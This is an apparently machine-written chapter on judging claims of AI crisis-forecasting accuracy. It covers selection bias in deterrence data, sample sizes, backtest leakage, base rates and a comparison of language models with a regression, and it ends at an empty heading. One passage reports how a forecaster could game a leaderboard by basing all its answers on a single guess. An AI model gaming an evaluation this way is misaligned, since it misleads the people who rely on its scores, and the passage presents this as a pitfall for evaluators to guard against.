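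Real data can mislead a system in this way too. Among Huth and Russett's crises after 1945, threats by nuclear-armed defenders succeeded in 12 of 15 cases, while threats by other defenders succeeded in 2 of 9. A system could easily learn that nuclear weapons make a defender's threats work. But only one of the 15 nuclear-armed defenders shared a border with the state it was protecting, compared with five of the nine others. Fearon concludes that challengers mostly avoided the vital interests of nuclear powers and probed distant ones. If so, the 80% success rate is a poor guide to crises in which a nuclear-armed state's own border is under threat.

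The defending government in the invented crisis should therefore ask what its neighbor expected before it massed its troops. If the neighbor assumed that the government would reinforce and went ahead anyway, reinforcement may change as little as Serbia's mobilization did. If the neighbor expected no response, it would learn something new from reinforcement. Huth found that threats succeeded more often when the defender matched the challenger's military moves without exceeding them, which gives some support to measured reinforcement. But the firm's 90% depends on the neighbor's earlier expectations, which a table of 30 crises and their outcomes does not include.

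### Modeling the choices behind a crisis

The main statistical reply to this problem is to model the states' choices directly. An ordinary model looks for facts that go with attack or peace. A structural model specifies who decides what and in which order, then estimates what the states must have wanted for the recorded outcomes to make sense. Signorino and Tarar, in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (2006), built one for the 58 crises. In their model the challenger first decides whether to attack, and the defender then decides whether to fight or give in. If *p* is the chance that the defender fights, the challenger attacks when

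*p* × (value of war) + (1 − *p*) × (value of the defender giving in) > value of peace.

A stronger defender makes war less attractive to the challenger but also raises *p*, so strengthening a weak defender can make war more likely before it makes it less likely. In one set of scenarios, a defender with half the challenger's forces almost always gave in, and the chance of war was only 2%. With three-quarters of the challenger's forces, the defender would fight but could not yet deter an attack, and the chance of war rose to 96%. When the defender had a quarter more forces than the challenger, the chance fell to 24%. The scenarios also varied trade and arms supplies, so troop numbers do not explain the whole change. Even so, a government deciding whether to reinforce a border would want to know about this rise and fall, which a simple statistical model could easily miss.

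These results depend on strong assumptions. Signorino and Tarar assume that each state chooses the option it expects to be best, and that the hidden parts of the states' preferences follow a bell curve and are unrelated to one another. They also decide which facts can affect which preferences. In their model, for example, a defender's measured military response can change how much the challenger values peace but not how much it values war.

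The model also leaves out the choice at the center of Fearon's argument, because it begins after the challenger has made its threat and the defender has answered. Signorino and Tarar say they lacked data on the earlier stage and that selection may have affected their results. In their estimates, an alliance between the defender and the threatened state makes war more attractive to the challenger, which they suspect is a result of selection.

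The model fits 93% of the outcomes, but it uses 21 estimated coefficients for 58 crises, so a close fit is unsurprising. In a harder test, Signorino and Tarar removed two Soviet-Japanese crises over Manchukuo, in 1937 and 1938, and estimated the model again from the other 56. It correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would back down in the first and gave a 97% chance of war in the second. That is encouraging, but they had already chosen the model's variables using all 58 crises. Crisman-Cox (2023), in *Detecting and Correcting for Separation in Strategic Choice Models*, warns that ordinary estimates can become greatly exaggerated when some combination of facts perfectly separates one outcome from another, as happens easily in small samples. Methods that penalize extreme estimates do better.

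*Revealing Preferences* (Lewis and Schultz, 2003) develops a method based on a fuller game, which includes the decision whether to challenge. The method requires data on cases where a state could have challenged but did not, so researchers have to decide what counts as an opportunity. Jonathan Wand (2006) found that differences Lewis and Schultz had attributed to how states learn from each other's signals came instead from assumptions about how the types of states were distributed. *Estimating signaling games in international relations* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2019) tested standard techniques in simulations where the right answers were known. The techniques often failed to recover those answers, however large the sample, and the paper's three alternative methods did better. Structural models can at least represent the selection problem, but a developer who uses one should show how much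 the forecast changes under other reasonable assumptions.

### How much of the outcome anyone can foresee

Even a complete record of challenges made and not made might leave the outcome of a crisis hard to predict. Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that this follows from why states fight. War destroys lives and property, so if both sides could foresee its result, they would usually do better to agree on that result without fighting. Anything both can see, such as the size of their armies, affects the terms of the deal. War happens when one side misjudges what the other will accept, and each has reason to bluff about that. So whatever turns a crisis into a war tends to be hidden from the participants, and usually from outside observers too.

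Gartzke concluded that analysts might become good at predicting crises but would do little better than chance at predicting which of them become wars. In Gartzke's simple example, states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each would have an even chance of winning a war. War would cost A 20 and B some amount between 0 and *C*. Every value in that range is equally likely, and only B knows the actual amount. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

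The original article put the chance of war at 50%, but that was a mistake, which Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, corrected. If A demands 50 + *x*, B keeps 50 − *x* by accepting and expects 50 minus its own cost from fighting. B therefore fights if its cost is below *x*, which has probability *x*/*C*. A larger demand brings A more if B accepts but makes war more likely. The best choice for A is *x* = *C*/2 − 10, so the chance of war is

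1/2 − 10/*C*.

When *C* is 50, A demands 65 and the chance of war is 30%. When *C* is 20 or less, A demands no more than 50 and there is no war.

The correction weakens Gartzke's conclusion considerably. Crises can differ in their risk of war, and an observer who knows how uncertain the two sides are about each other can tell the dangerous ones from the safe ones. The historical record fits this account better than it fits a coin toss, since crises that began with violence have escalated about three times as often as those that began with a nonviolent military move. The model also allows for the firm's 90%, which is exactly the chance of peace when *C* is 25. But when *C* is 50, the best possible forecast from public information is a 70% chance of peace, with an expected Brier score of 0.21. A system that regularly gave 90% in such crises would be overconfident, however advanced it was.

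Secret intelligence could reduce the uncertainty. If an outside government learned B's exact cost and told no one, it could predict the outcome every time. If A learned it, A would adjust its demand and avoid war. Partial information would also make war less likely. Suppose *C* is 50 and A's spies discover only whether B's cost is above or below 25. If it is above, A can safely demand 75. If it is below, A demands 52.5 and runs a 10% risk of war. The overall chance of war falls from 30% to 5%, but whether war occurs still depends on something A does not know.

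Some of what matters in a crisis is still undecided, so even a spy could not discover it. On August 1, 1914, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the French ambassador that France must decide without counting on British help. Britain declared war on Germany three days later. Fearon notes that British leaders did not know how public opinion would turn out. A spy who could read every government document in London would have found a Cabinet that was divided and undecided.

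Better AI might find patterns in public information that people miss. But if both governments can buy similar systems, those patterns will also influence what they demand and what they accept. Gartzke compares this to financial markets, where traders build known information into share prices. The comparison holds only if leaders' beliefs are right on average. Lebow and Stein, however, think that leaders under strong pressure to act distort or ignore an opponent's warnings. If those errors follow a pattern, a system could learn it and predict some wars that the governments do not expect. A developer who claims this advantage should be able to say which errors the system detects and show that it detected them before the outcome was known.

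Some wars may also begin without any misjudgment. If a state expects its rival to become much stronger, it may fight now because the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Gartzke considers such wars rare but offers little evidence, and he cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. A forecaster could look for visible signs that the neighbor at the border has this motive, which reinforcing the border would not remove. One such sign would be a large rearmament program that the defending state will complete in a few years.

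## Calculating how many cases a claim of accuracy needs

A system with a true accuracy of 80% would get at least 27 of 30 crises right about 12% of the time, so the firm's record could be due to luck. The number of cases needed to rule out luck depends on what the firm claims, and for most claims about crises a government would have to wait decades to collect that many.

### What 27 out of 30 shows

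Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. If a system's true accuracy is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of exactly *k* right answers in *n* cases is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are right. The bottom of the exact interval is the accuracy at which the system would have only a 2.5% chance of doing this well or better. The top is the accuracy at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of doing this badly or worse. For 27 out of 30, the interval runs from 73% to 98%. The firm's system may be wrong once in 50 crises or once in four.

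A common shortcut replaces this calculation with a bell curve. If *a* is the observed accuracy, the interval is

*a* ± 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*),

which here gives 79% to 101%, and no system can be right 101% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried the shortcut on 80,000 simulated tests of between 3 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. After a perfect score, the interval shrinks to nothing, as if the test had proved the system infallible. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a formula called the Wilson interval, because the exact method tends to give ranges that are slightly too wide. For the firm it makes little difference, since the Wilson interval is 74% to 97%.

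Both intervals include 80%, the score of the lazy forecaster who always answers "no escalation." A sharper comparison looks only at the five crises on which the two disagree, where the system was right four times and the lazy forecaster once. If neither were better than the other, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the system would win at least four of the five with probability

(5 + 1)/2⁵ = 6/32 ≈ 19%.

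Researchers conventionally ask for a probability of 5% or less. If the firm kept the same proportions over 60 crises, the split would be 8 to 2 and the probability 5.5%. Over 90 crises, the split would be 12 to 3 and the probability 1.8%.

There is even less evidence on the cases that matter most. The system caught four of six escalations, and the exact interval for that rate runs from 22% to 96%. When it forecast no escalation, serious fighting followed 8% of the time, with an interval of 1% to 26%, so an official who relies on that forecast could be accepting a one-in-four chance of serious fighting.

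### How many cases would be enough

Suppose the firm wants to show that its system is more than 90% accurate. A system that is right exactly 90% of the time has a 0.9ⁿ chance of getting *n* cases right in a row. This falls below 5% at *n* = 29, so 29 straight successes would be enough at the 5% significance level. For 99% accuracy, the same calculation gives 299. Each mistake increases the number of cases needed.

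| Mistakes | Cases needed to show accuracy above 90% | Cases needed to show accuracy above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 773 |

The firm has already made three mistakes, so it would need another 46 crises without an error. Even that would prove little if the test cases were easy. Where only 1% of disputes escalate, someone who always predicts no escalation has a 75% chance of being right 29 times in a row.

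The border forecast states a probability, so a buyer would want to know whether events given 90% really happen 90% of the time. Suppose the truth is 80%. The number of cases needed to expose the error is approximately

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²,

where *p*₀ is the stated 90% and *p*₁ the true 80%. The 1.645 limits the risk of rejecting a correct forecast to 5%. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of catching a wrong one, which statisticians call its power. The answer is 69, or about 70. In practice, the buyer would collect 70 such forecasts and reject the 90% if the adversary failed to stand down in 12 or more. A correct forecaster would fail this test 4% of the time, and the overconfident one 77% of the time. With 30 cases, a comparable test would catch the overconfident forecaster only 39% of the time.

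It takes far more cases to show that a rival who says 80% has the better Brier score. Whenever the adversary stands down, the forecaster who said 90% scores better by 0.03. Whenever it does not, the rival scores better by 0.17. If the true chance is 80%, the rival's average lead is 0.01 per case, but the lead varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.08. The number of cases needed is

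*n* = [(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.08/0.01]² ≈ 400.

The two scores would be equal if the true chance were 85%. So to show that the rival is better, the test has to distinguish 80% from 85%, a gap half as wide as the one between 80% and 90%.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) reaches a similar figure for events with a true probability of 50%. Over 100 questions, a forecaster who is always off by ten percentage points has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance is 2%. MacKay won a football-forecasting tournament in the University of York's mathematics department in 2010 by a margin of 0.002 over 64 matches, and attributed the win to luck. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) simulated a similar contest and found that its winner would have needed about 576 matches to be 95% sure of finishing first,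 even if the winner's probabilities had been exactly right.

A government that compares several vendors may choose one whose top score was partly luck. Simulations in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) showed that the winner of a 100-question tournament with many contestants is less likely than one would expect to be among the few best forecasters. If ten firms each had a system with a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors were independent, there would be a 73% chance that at least one system scored 27 or more out of 30. The buyer should therefore ask how many systems, or versions of one system, each firm tried before it advertised its score.

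### From cases to years

The International Crisis Behavior Project lists 512 crises over 104 years, or about five a year. To estimate how long a government would wait for evidence about a single opponent, suppose an unusually quarrelsome neighbor has a crisis every two years.

| What the record has to show | Cases | Years, all crises worldwide | Years, this neighbor only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above 90%, with no mistakes | 29 | 6 | 58 |
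| A stated 90% is wrong when the truth is 80% | 70 | 14 | 140 |
| Accuracy above 99%, with no mistakes | 299 | 60 | 598 |
| A forecaster who says 80% beats one who says 90% | 400 | 80 | 800 |

The worldwide figures are optimistic. Fourteen years would be enough to check the 90% claim only if the system gave a forecast of about 90% in every crisis worldwide. If it did so in one crisis out of four, the wait would be 56 years. The firm would also have to leave the system unchanged throughout, or the record would combine results from different systems.

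The system cannot be validated on cases from a single neighbor, because collecting enough of them would take 140 years. In that time the state would go through many leaders and probably more than one form of government, so the early cases would no longer be about the same adversary. Any evidence that the system can forecast this neighbor's behavior has to come mainly from its performance on other states.

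### When cases are related

All these numbers assume independent cases, but a system that misreads one crisis between two rivals may misread their next one for the same reason. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the related ones. If the cases fall into groups of *m*, and the correlation between results within a group is *r*, it is

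*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

The cases are independent when *r* = 0. When *r* = 1, the system gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong, so a whole group counts as one case. Suppose the firm's 30 crises come from six rivalries with five crises each, and *r* is 0.5. The effective sample size is then 30/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 10. Nine right out of ten is also 90%, but the exact interval runs from 55% to almost 100%. Testing the stated 90% takes 70 independent cases, which with this grouping and *r* means 210 crises, or 42 years of crises worldwide.

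The debate over nuclear superiority provides a real example, because Kroenig's 52 entries count each of 26 disputes twice. If one side's result fully determines the other's, *m* is 2 and *r* is 1, so the effective sample size is 26. Higgins corrected coding errors and a small-sample bias in the method meant to adjust for related cases, and concluded that the original result had been stated with too much confidence. The result was also extremely sensitive to coding choices. Bowyer and colleagues found the same small-sample problem in AI tests with several questions about each passage of text, where the usual correction for grouping still produced misleading intervals when there were few passages.

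A forecaster can exploit related cases to improve its chance of ranking first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system in 2023 that must answer many questions about American politics in 2025. The system could guess who will win the presidential election and base every answer on that guess. It would do very well half the time, and would be more likely to top the rankings than a system that gave honest probabilities. The same strategy could work on thirty questions about one war if most of the answers depended on whether a ceasefire held. A buyer should therefore count the wars or rivalries that a test covers, as well as the questions.

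### Outcomes that have never happened

Some of the outcomes that officials fear most are missing from the record. If an event has probability *p* in each case, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest probability that the record leaves plausible,

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For example, after 30 crises without a nuclear explosion, the risk per crisis could still be about 10%.

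None of the crises between nuclear-armed states in Kroenig's data led to nuclear use. Counting the 26 disputes gives an upper bound of 11% on the chance of nuclear use per crisis. Counting all 52 entries would lower the bound to about 6%, but the data list each dispute once for each side, and a nuclear war would involve both. At 11% per crisis, the chance of nuclear use at least once in the next ten such crises would be 68%. The true risk may be tiny, and there are good reasons to think that leaders take great care to avoid nuclear war, but those reasons are not based on this count.

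The bound also assumes that all 26 disputes carried the same risk, which *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* gives reason to doubt. If only five of them resembled the crisis at hand, the bound would be 45%. (The 3/*n* approximation would give 60%, but it is inaccurate for very small samples.) Showing from a clean record alone that the risk is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 crises, so no one can check a system's forecast of a 0.1% chance of nuclear use against history, even if it is right.

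### Why rare cases carry most of the information

If the firm tested its system on 100 more crises that did not escalate, it would learn more about false alarms. But its estimate of the share of escalations the system catches would still rest on six cases and range from 22% to 96%.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, showed that the same is true when researchers fit a statistical model. They assembled 303,814 observations, one for each pair of countries in each year since the Second World War. Only 1,042 of these, or 0.34%, were at war. Logistic regression, the standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, gives each observation a weight in the precision of its estimates that depends on

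*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the estimated probability of war. This is largest when *p* is 50% and almost zero when *p* is. A model with any skill gives higher probabilities to the pairs that did go to war, so those pairs count for more. If it gives one pair a 5% chance of war and another 0.1%, the first carries nearly 50 times the weight.

King and Zeng therefore recommend collecting data on every war and a small random sample of the peaceful cases, then correcting for the sampling. This could save up to 99% of data collection costs, and researchers could spend the savings on learning more about each case. That is attractive for crisis forecasting, because facts about what leaders expected are expensive to collect and probably matter more than data on another thousand peaceful years between distant countries.

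The shortcut fails if the two groups differ in some other way. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver-cancer patients from a local hospital with healthy people from the whole population. The patients have also sought medical care and had the right tests, so a researcher could mistake the habits of people who go to doctors for causes of cancer. A developer could make a similar mistake by drawing on the work of historians, who write more about crises that ended in war. The system might learn that crises with well-documented cabinet quarrels tend to escalate, when historians had looked for quarrels because there had been a war.

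Logistic regression also tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, even with thousands of observations. King and Zeng provide corrections and report that researchers almost never used them. A buyer whose system relies on logistic regression should ask whether the developer applied these corrections, because the error makes war look less likely than it is.

The correction for sampling also affects the firm's headline figure. Its system caught 4 of 6 escalations and raised a false alarm in 1 of 24 quiet crises. If both rates held elsewhere, its accuracy would depend on how common escalation was.

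| Share of crises that escalate | System's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no escalation" |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 84% | 58% |
| 20% | 90% | 80% |
| 1% | 96% | 99% |

At a 1% escalation rate, the system's accuracy would be higher than the brochure's figure but lower than that of a forecaster who always predicts no escalation, and about six in seven of its warnings would be false. The system might still be worth having if a missed war does far more harm than a false alarm.

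### Why a test cannot consist only of disasters

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* why judging forecasters only on the rare cases rewards alarmists, even though those cases hold most of the information. Governments and newspapers often judge forecasters this way, because they ask who saw it coming only after something terrible has happened. To illustrate the problem, suppose an alarmist also forecasts the firm's 30 crises and gives each one a 90% chance of escalation.

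| Forecaster | Brier score on the six escalations | Brier score on all 30 crises |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's system | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Always says 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Always says 90% | 0.01 | 0.65 |

If we scored the three forecasters only on the six escalations, the alarmist would rank first despite being by far the worst. King and Zeng's method avoids this error by keeping a sample of peaceful cases and weighting them to match their share of all cases.

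Lerch and colleagues tested the effect on 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible prediction each time, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to that prediction. Across all outcomes, the extremist's average squared error was about ten times as large, 6.96 against 0.67. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was smaller, 1.61 against 2.12. This reversal disappeared when outcomes were highly predictable, because the first forecaster could then predict the extremes. Crises are probably not that predictable, particularly if Gartzke is right that wars depend on what the two sides hide from each other.

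Forecasters who expect to be judged only after a catastrophe have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that they lose nothing by raising false alarms, since no one examines the warnings that came to nothing. The penalties for not raising an alarm can be severe. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people, although the scientists later won their appeal.

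The remedy is to sort cases by forecast rather than by outcome. A buyer can take every crisis that the system gave at least an 80% chance of escalation, including the false alarms, and count how many escalated. Lerch and colleagues also describe scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration, and in their simulation these scores restored the best forecaster to first place. But in further simulations the weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at telling good forecasts from bad, so they do not make up for a shortage of cases.

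### Claims that something has changed

Showing that crises have changed from one period to another takes more cases than showing a success rate, because each period needs enough cases of its own. This makes it harder to test an objection that a government might reasonably raise, that old crises no longer matter because the world has changed.

In the 2016 book *Cheap Threats*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued that American threats lost credibility once the United States found cheaper ways to use force. Her evidence included a fall in the success rate of US threats from 55% during the Cold War to 25% afterward. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser pointed out that these percentages come from only 19 cases, 11 in the first period and 8 in the second, so they represent six successes and two. If the true success rate had not changed, a difference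 at least this large in either direction would arise about 20% of the time by Sechser's test, and about 35% by an exact test better suited to so few cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 55% to 25%, a researcher would need about 30 cases in each period.

Sechser also questioned three of the six Cold War successes. Chamberlain credits a nuclear threat with ending the Korean War, but there is no evidence that the threat reached China. In 1970, mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped Syria's tanks, and the American fleet was there to deter the Soviet Union. After the US bombing in 1972, North Vietnam signed almost the same agreement it had accepted three months earlier. Reclassifying the three as failures lowers the Cold War rate to 27%, and the fall disappears. Sechser grants that the cases are ambiguous, but a finding that depends on how one classifies them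 is too weak to base a forecast on.

Even long records do not always settle a question. Many scholars believe that a "long peace" began after the Second World War. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tests this belief on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. In the largest quarter of these wars, at least 26,625 people died in battle per war. Nineteen of these large wars began between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years.

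If the 24 large wars had fallen at random across those 181 years, the chance of five or fewer in the last 64 would have been about 10%. But people chose to examine those 64 years because they looked peaceful. Clauset allowed for this by simulating histories that kept the dates of the 95 wars but drew the size of each at random from the actual sizes, so each war was as likely to be large as any other. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. Clauset then extended the simulations into the future and found that the long peace would have to last about another century before it stood out clearly from chance. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

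Clauset concludes that if the causes of war did change, the shift cannot have been dramatic. But the observed rate of large wars fell by half, which would matter a great deal if the underlying rate had also fallen, and 64 years were not enough to tell whether it had. Similarly, a firm that trains its system only on recent crises may be right that older ones are obsolete, but it can't expect to prove this from the data.

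Researchers can shorten the wait by adding information or assumptions. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset suggested that a model that included who fought, where and why might need fewer years. *Pi-Change* (2026) analyzed combat deaths with an algorithm that was given a prior expectation of changes in 1914 and 1939. Its results supported the long peace, but less strongly than if the algorithm had found those dates unprompted. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) estimated that battle deaths changed around 1950, though 1939 and 1965 were also likely candidates. To narrow this down, it added data on how often writers used relevant words, which helps only if language and war changed at the same time.

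## Testing on past crises without giving away the answer

A backtest runs a forecaster on past cases whose outcomes the testers already know. It can cover a century of crises in an afternoon, while waiting for new ones may take decades. The danger is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the forecaster during the test and makes it look better than it is.

### How to run a backtest

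A sound backtest has five steps.

1. **Freeze the method.** The developer fixes the model, its inputs, the question and the threshold for a warning before seeing any test results.
2. **Split the cases by time.** The system learns from crises up to a certain date and forecasts only later ones. With a random split, it could learn from the 1999 crisis between India and Pakistan and then "forecast" the one in 1990.
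3. **Use only what was known on the day.** This is harder than it sounds, because organizations revise their figures. The energy company Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original numbers, as Paleka and colleagues point out.
4. **Compare with simple rules.** These include the base rate and "next month will be like this month."
5. **Report every version tried.** The best of many scores is usually partly luck.

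Capable researchers have slipped at each of these steps, often without noticing.

### The instability model that passed its test

One of the best-documented backtests in political forecasting comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. Its model forecasts instability within countries, such as civil wars, genocides and the collapse of democracies, rather than crises between them. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) identified 141 outbreaks between 1955 and 2003, of which 117 had usable data from two years earlier, and compared each of the 117 with three stable countries from the same region and year.

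The team tried many variables and kept four: regime type, infant mortality, whether at least four neighboring states had major armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority. The odds of instability were more than 30 times as high in partial democracies split by factions as in full autocracies. Two years ahead, the model correctly classified about 80% of the outbreaks and 82% of the stable cases.

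The team then asked how well an analyst with this model would have done from 1994 onward. They estimated the model's weights from data up to 1994 and ranked almost every country by its risk for 1995. They repeated this for each year up to 2004, adding a year of data each time. Of the 21 outbreaks in that decade, 18 occurred in the fifth of countries that the model ranked as most at risk.

This was a serious test because it moved forward in time and covered nearly all countries, including the borderline ones that the original comparison had left out by requiring stable countries to stay stable for years afterward. But Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the four variables and the regime categories using data up to 2003, so no analyst could have had this model in 1994. They set the threshold at four neighbors because that gave the greatest accuracy, although only 11 of the 117 outbreaks had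 occurred in countries that met it.

Only four of the 21 outbreaks were new to the researchers, who added them in a later update. The model had placed three of these four in the top fifth. Random guessing would do that well about 3% of the time, so the model probably had some skill, but four cases are too few to measure how much.

In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues tested Goldstone and colleagues' model on other periods. Its predictive power varied substantially over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone's team had used for validation, and was relatively poor afterward. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, did not fully explain the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in two other models, one of which Chenoweth had built with Jay Ulfelder, a member of Goldstone's team.

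Choosing the variables using data up to 2003 could explain why the model did worse after that, but it does not easily explain why the model did better in 1995–2004 than in earlier decades, which supplied most of the outbreaks used to build it. The model may have suited the years after the Cold War unusually well, or the better results may have been due to chance. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

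A passed holdout test therefore shows only that a model worked in the holdout period. All 21 outbreaks happened in one decade, under the same international conditions, so in one sense the test had a sample of one. Good results also help to make a model famous, so famous models tend to have been tested in periods that suited them. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods and moving the date of the forecasts each time. The firm at the border should do the same, and its customers should expect the system to perform worse after they buy it than its advertised results suggest.

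### Leakage in models of civil war

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a much older method. All four results depended on leakage, and after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better.

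Three of the papers mishandled missing data. Researchers often fill gaps in a dataset with estimates calculated from the rest of it. One team did this for the training and test cases together, and two later papers incorrectly reused a dataset with filled gaps. Suppose, for example, many defense budgets are missing from a list of crises, and the known budgets are higher in crises that ended in war. Software that uses the outcomes to fill the gaps will put higher budgets into the test cases that ended in war, and the model can then infer the outcome from the budget.

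The fourth paper achieved nearly perfect accuracy because its inputs were stand-ins for civil war itself. A developer could make the same mistake by using the ICB catalogue's rating of the gravest threat in each crisis. If leaders began to fear for their country's survival only after the shooting started, including this rating in the model's first-day inputs would give it information about the later shooting.

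Information can also leak into a test when its cases are closely related to those in the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a medical study that claimed to make predictions about new patients but used images from the same patients in both the training and test sets. Splitting crises at random would likewise put crises between the same rivals in both sets. That might be acceptable if the firm claimed only to forecast the behavior of rivals in the training data, but a claim about unfamiliar adversaries requires excluding all crises between the tested rivals from that data.

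Readers needed the code and data to find the errors in the four papers. The problem also occurs outside political science. Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed 17 fields and found 329 affected papers. They propose that researchers complete a form justifying, step by step, why their model is free of leakage. A firm that refuses to show a customer its code could still let an independent body hold the test cases, as organizers of modeling competitions do.

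### What a balanced test set hides

Some tests make forecasting look easier than it is by including far too many conflicts. Herlé's master's thesis at HCSS, *Catching the trigger?* (2023), modeled disputes between pairs of states month by month from 1995 to 2014. Because peace was so common, Herlé kept only as many peaceful months as months of conflict, which left 9,736 cases. King and Zeng's work on rare events showed that balancing the training data can be sensible, but Herlé balanced the test set too, which the thesis acknowledges as a limitation.

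To see what this does, assume that a model catches 90% of the months with conflict and raises a false alarm in 10% of the peaceful ones. These rates are invented, not Herlé's. If conflict occurs in a share *b* of all cases, the share of alarms that are true is

0.9*b* / (0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)).

The world's roughly 19,000 pairs of states produce about 4.6 million monthly cases in 20 years. If Herlé's 4,868 conflict cases were the only conflicts among them, the base rate would be about 0.1%. Leaving out pairs with little reason to fight might raise it to 1%.

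| Share of cases with conflict | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 90% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

The model is equally good in every row. At a base rate of 1%, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to 0.9% for even half of its alarms to be true.

The same thing happened to the Goldstone model. In the matched sample, where one case in four was an outbreak, about 60% of its alarms were true. In the test on nearly all countries, it classified outbreaks and stable cases about as accurately as before, but only 18 of its 251 alarms (7%) were true. Such alarms might still help an agency that can watch 25 countries a year, but they would be a poor basis for mobilizing an army.

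The models in Herlé's thesis performed well at identifying months in which a dispute was taking place and how far it had escalated, but Herlé judged them inadequate at predicting when a dispute would begin. Governments rarely need a model to predict that an ongoing dispute may continue. Adding 268 measures based on news reports to 11 slow-changing facts about the two states did not improve the predictions.

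### Simple rules that are hard to beat

In 2003 James Fearon and David Laitin published one of the most cited studies of how civil wars begin. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) used that study's main model to forecast new civil wars from 2000 to 2009. With the alarm threshold set at a probability of 10%, the model caught 15 of the 40 new wars and raised 245 false alarms. Its Brier score, on which 0 is perfect, was 0.03, but giving every country the average risk of 3% every year would have scored the same.

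The test was harsh, because Ward and colleagues did not update the data after 1999 and let each country's risk accumulate until a war began. Fearon and Laitin had also set out to explain civil wars, not to forecast them. Even so, the result shows that variables can be statistically significant in a study of the past yet predict little about the next decade.

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) compared two language models with a logistic regression in 22 countries, most of them conflict zones. Each predicted whether deaths in the next 30 days would exceed the recent level by more than 30%. The regression received 11 facts about recent violence, such as the number of deaths and whether they were rising, but not the name of the country. The language models received only the country and the dates. In a second round, they also received three months of event counts.

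Nemkova scored them on 660 cases, of which 132 escalated. The measure, called F1, combines the share of escalations a forecaster catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Forecaster | F1 |
|---|---|
| Regression with 11 features | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 |
| Always predicting escalation | 0.333 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with event counts | 0.252 |
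| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.168 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with the least English-language news coverage per violent event. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in the 120 cases from the countries with the most coverage, and so missed all five escalations that occurred. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into types rather than forecasting what would happen in them.

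The comparison was uneven because the regression had data on recent deaths that the language models did not. Both language models also date from 2024 and were well behind the best available by 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The regression caught 59% of the escalations, but about seven in ten of its alarms were false. Nemkova's method is still worth copying. The government has little reason to buy the firm's system if it cannot beat a regression with 11 inputs on the same cases.

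### Language models that know how the crisis ended

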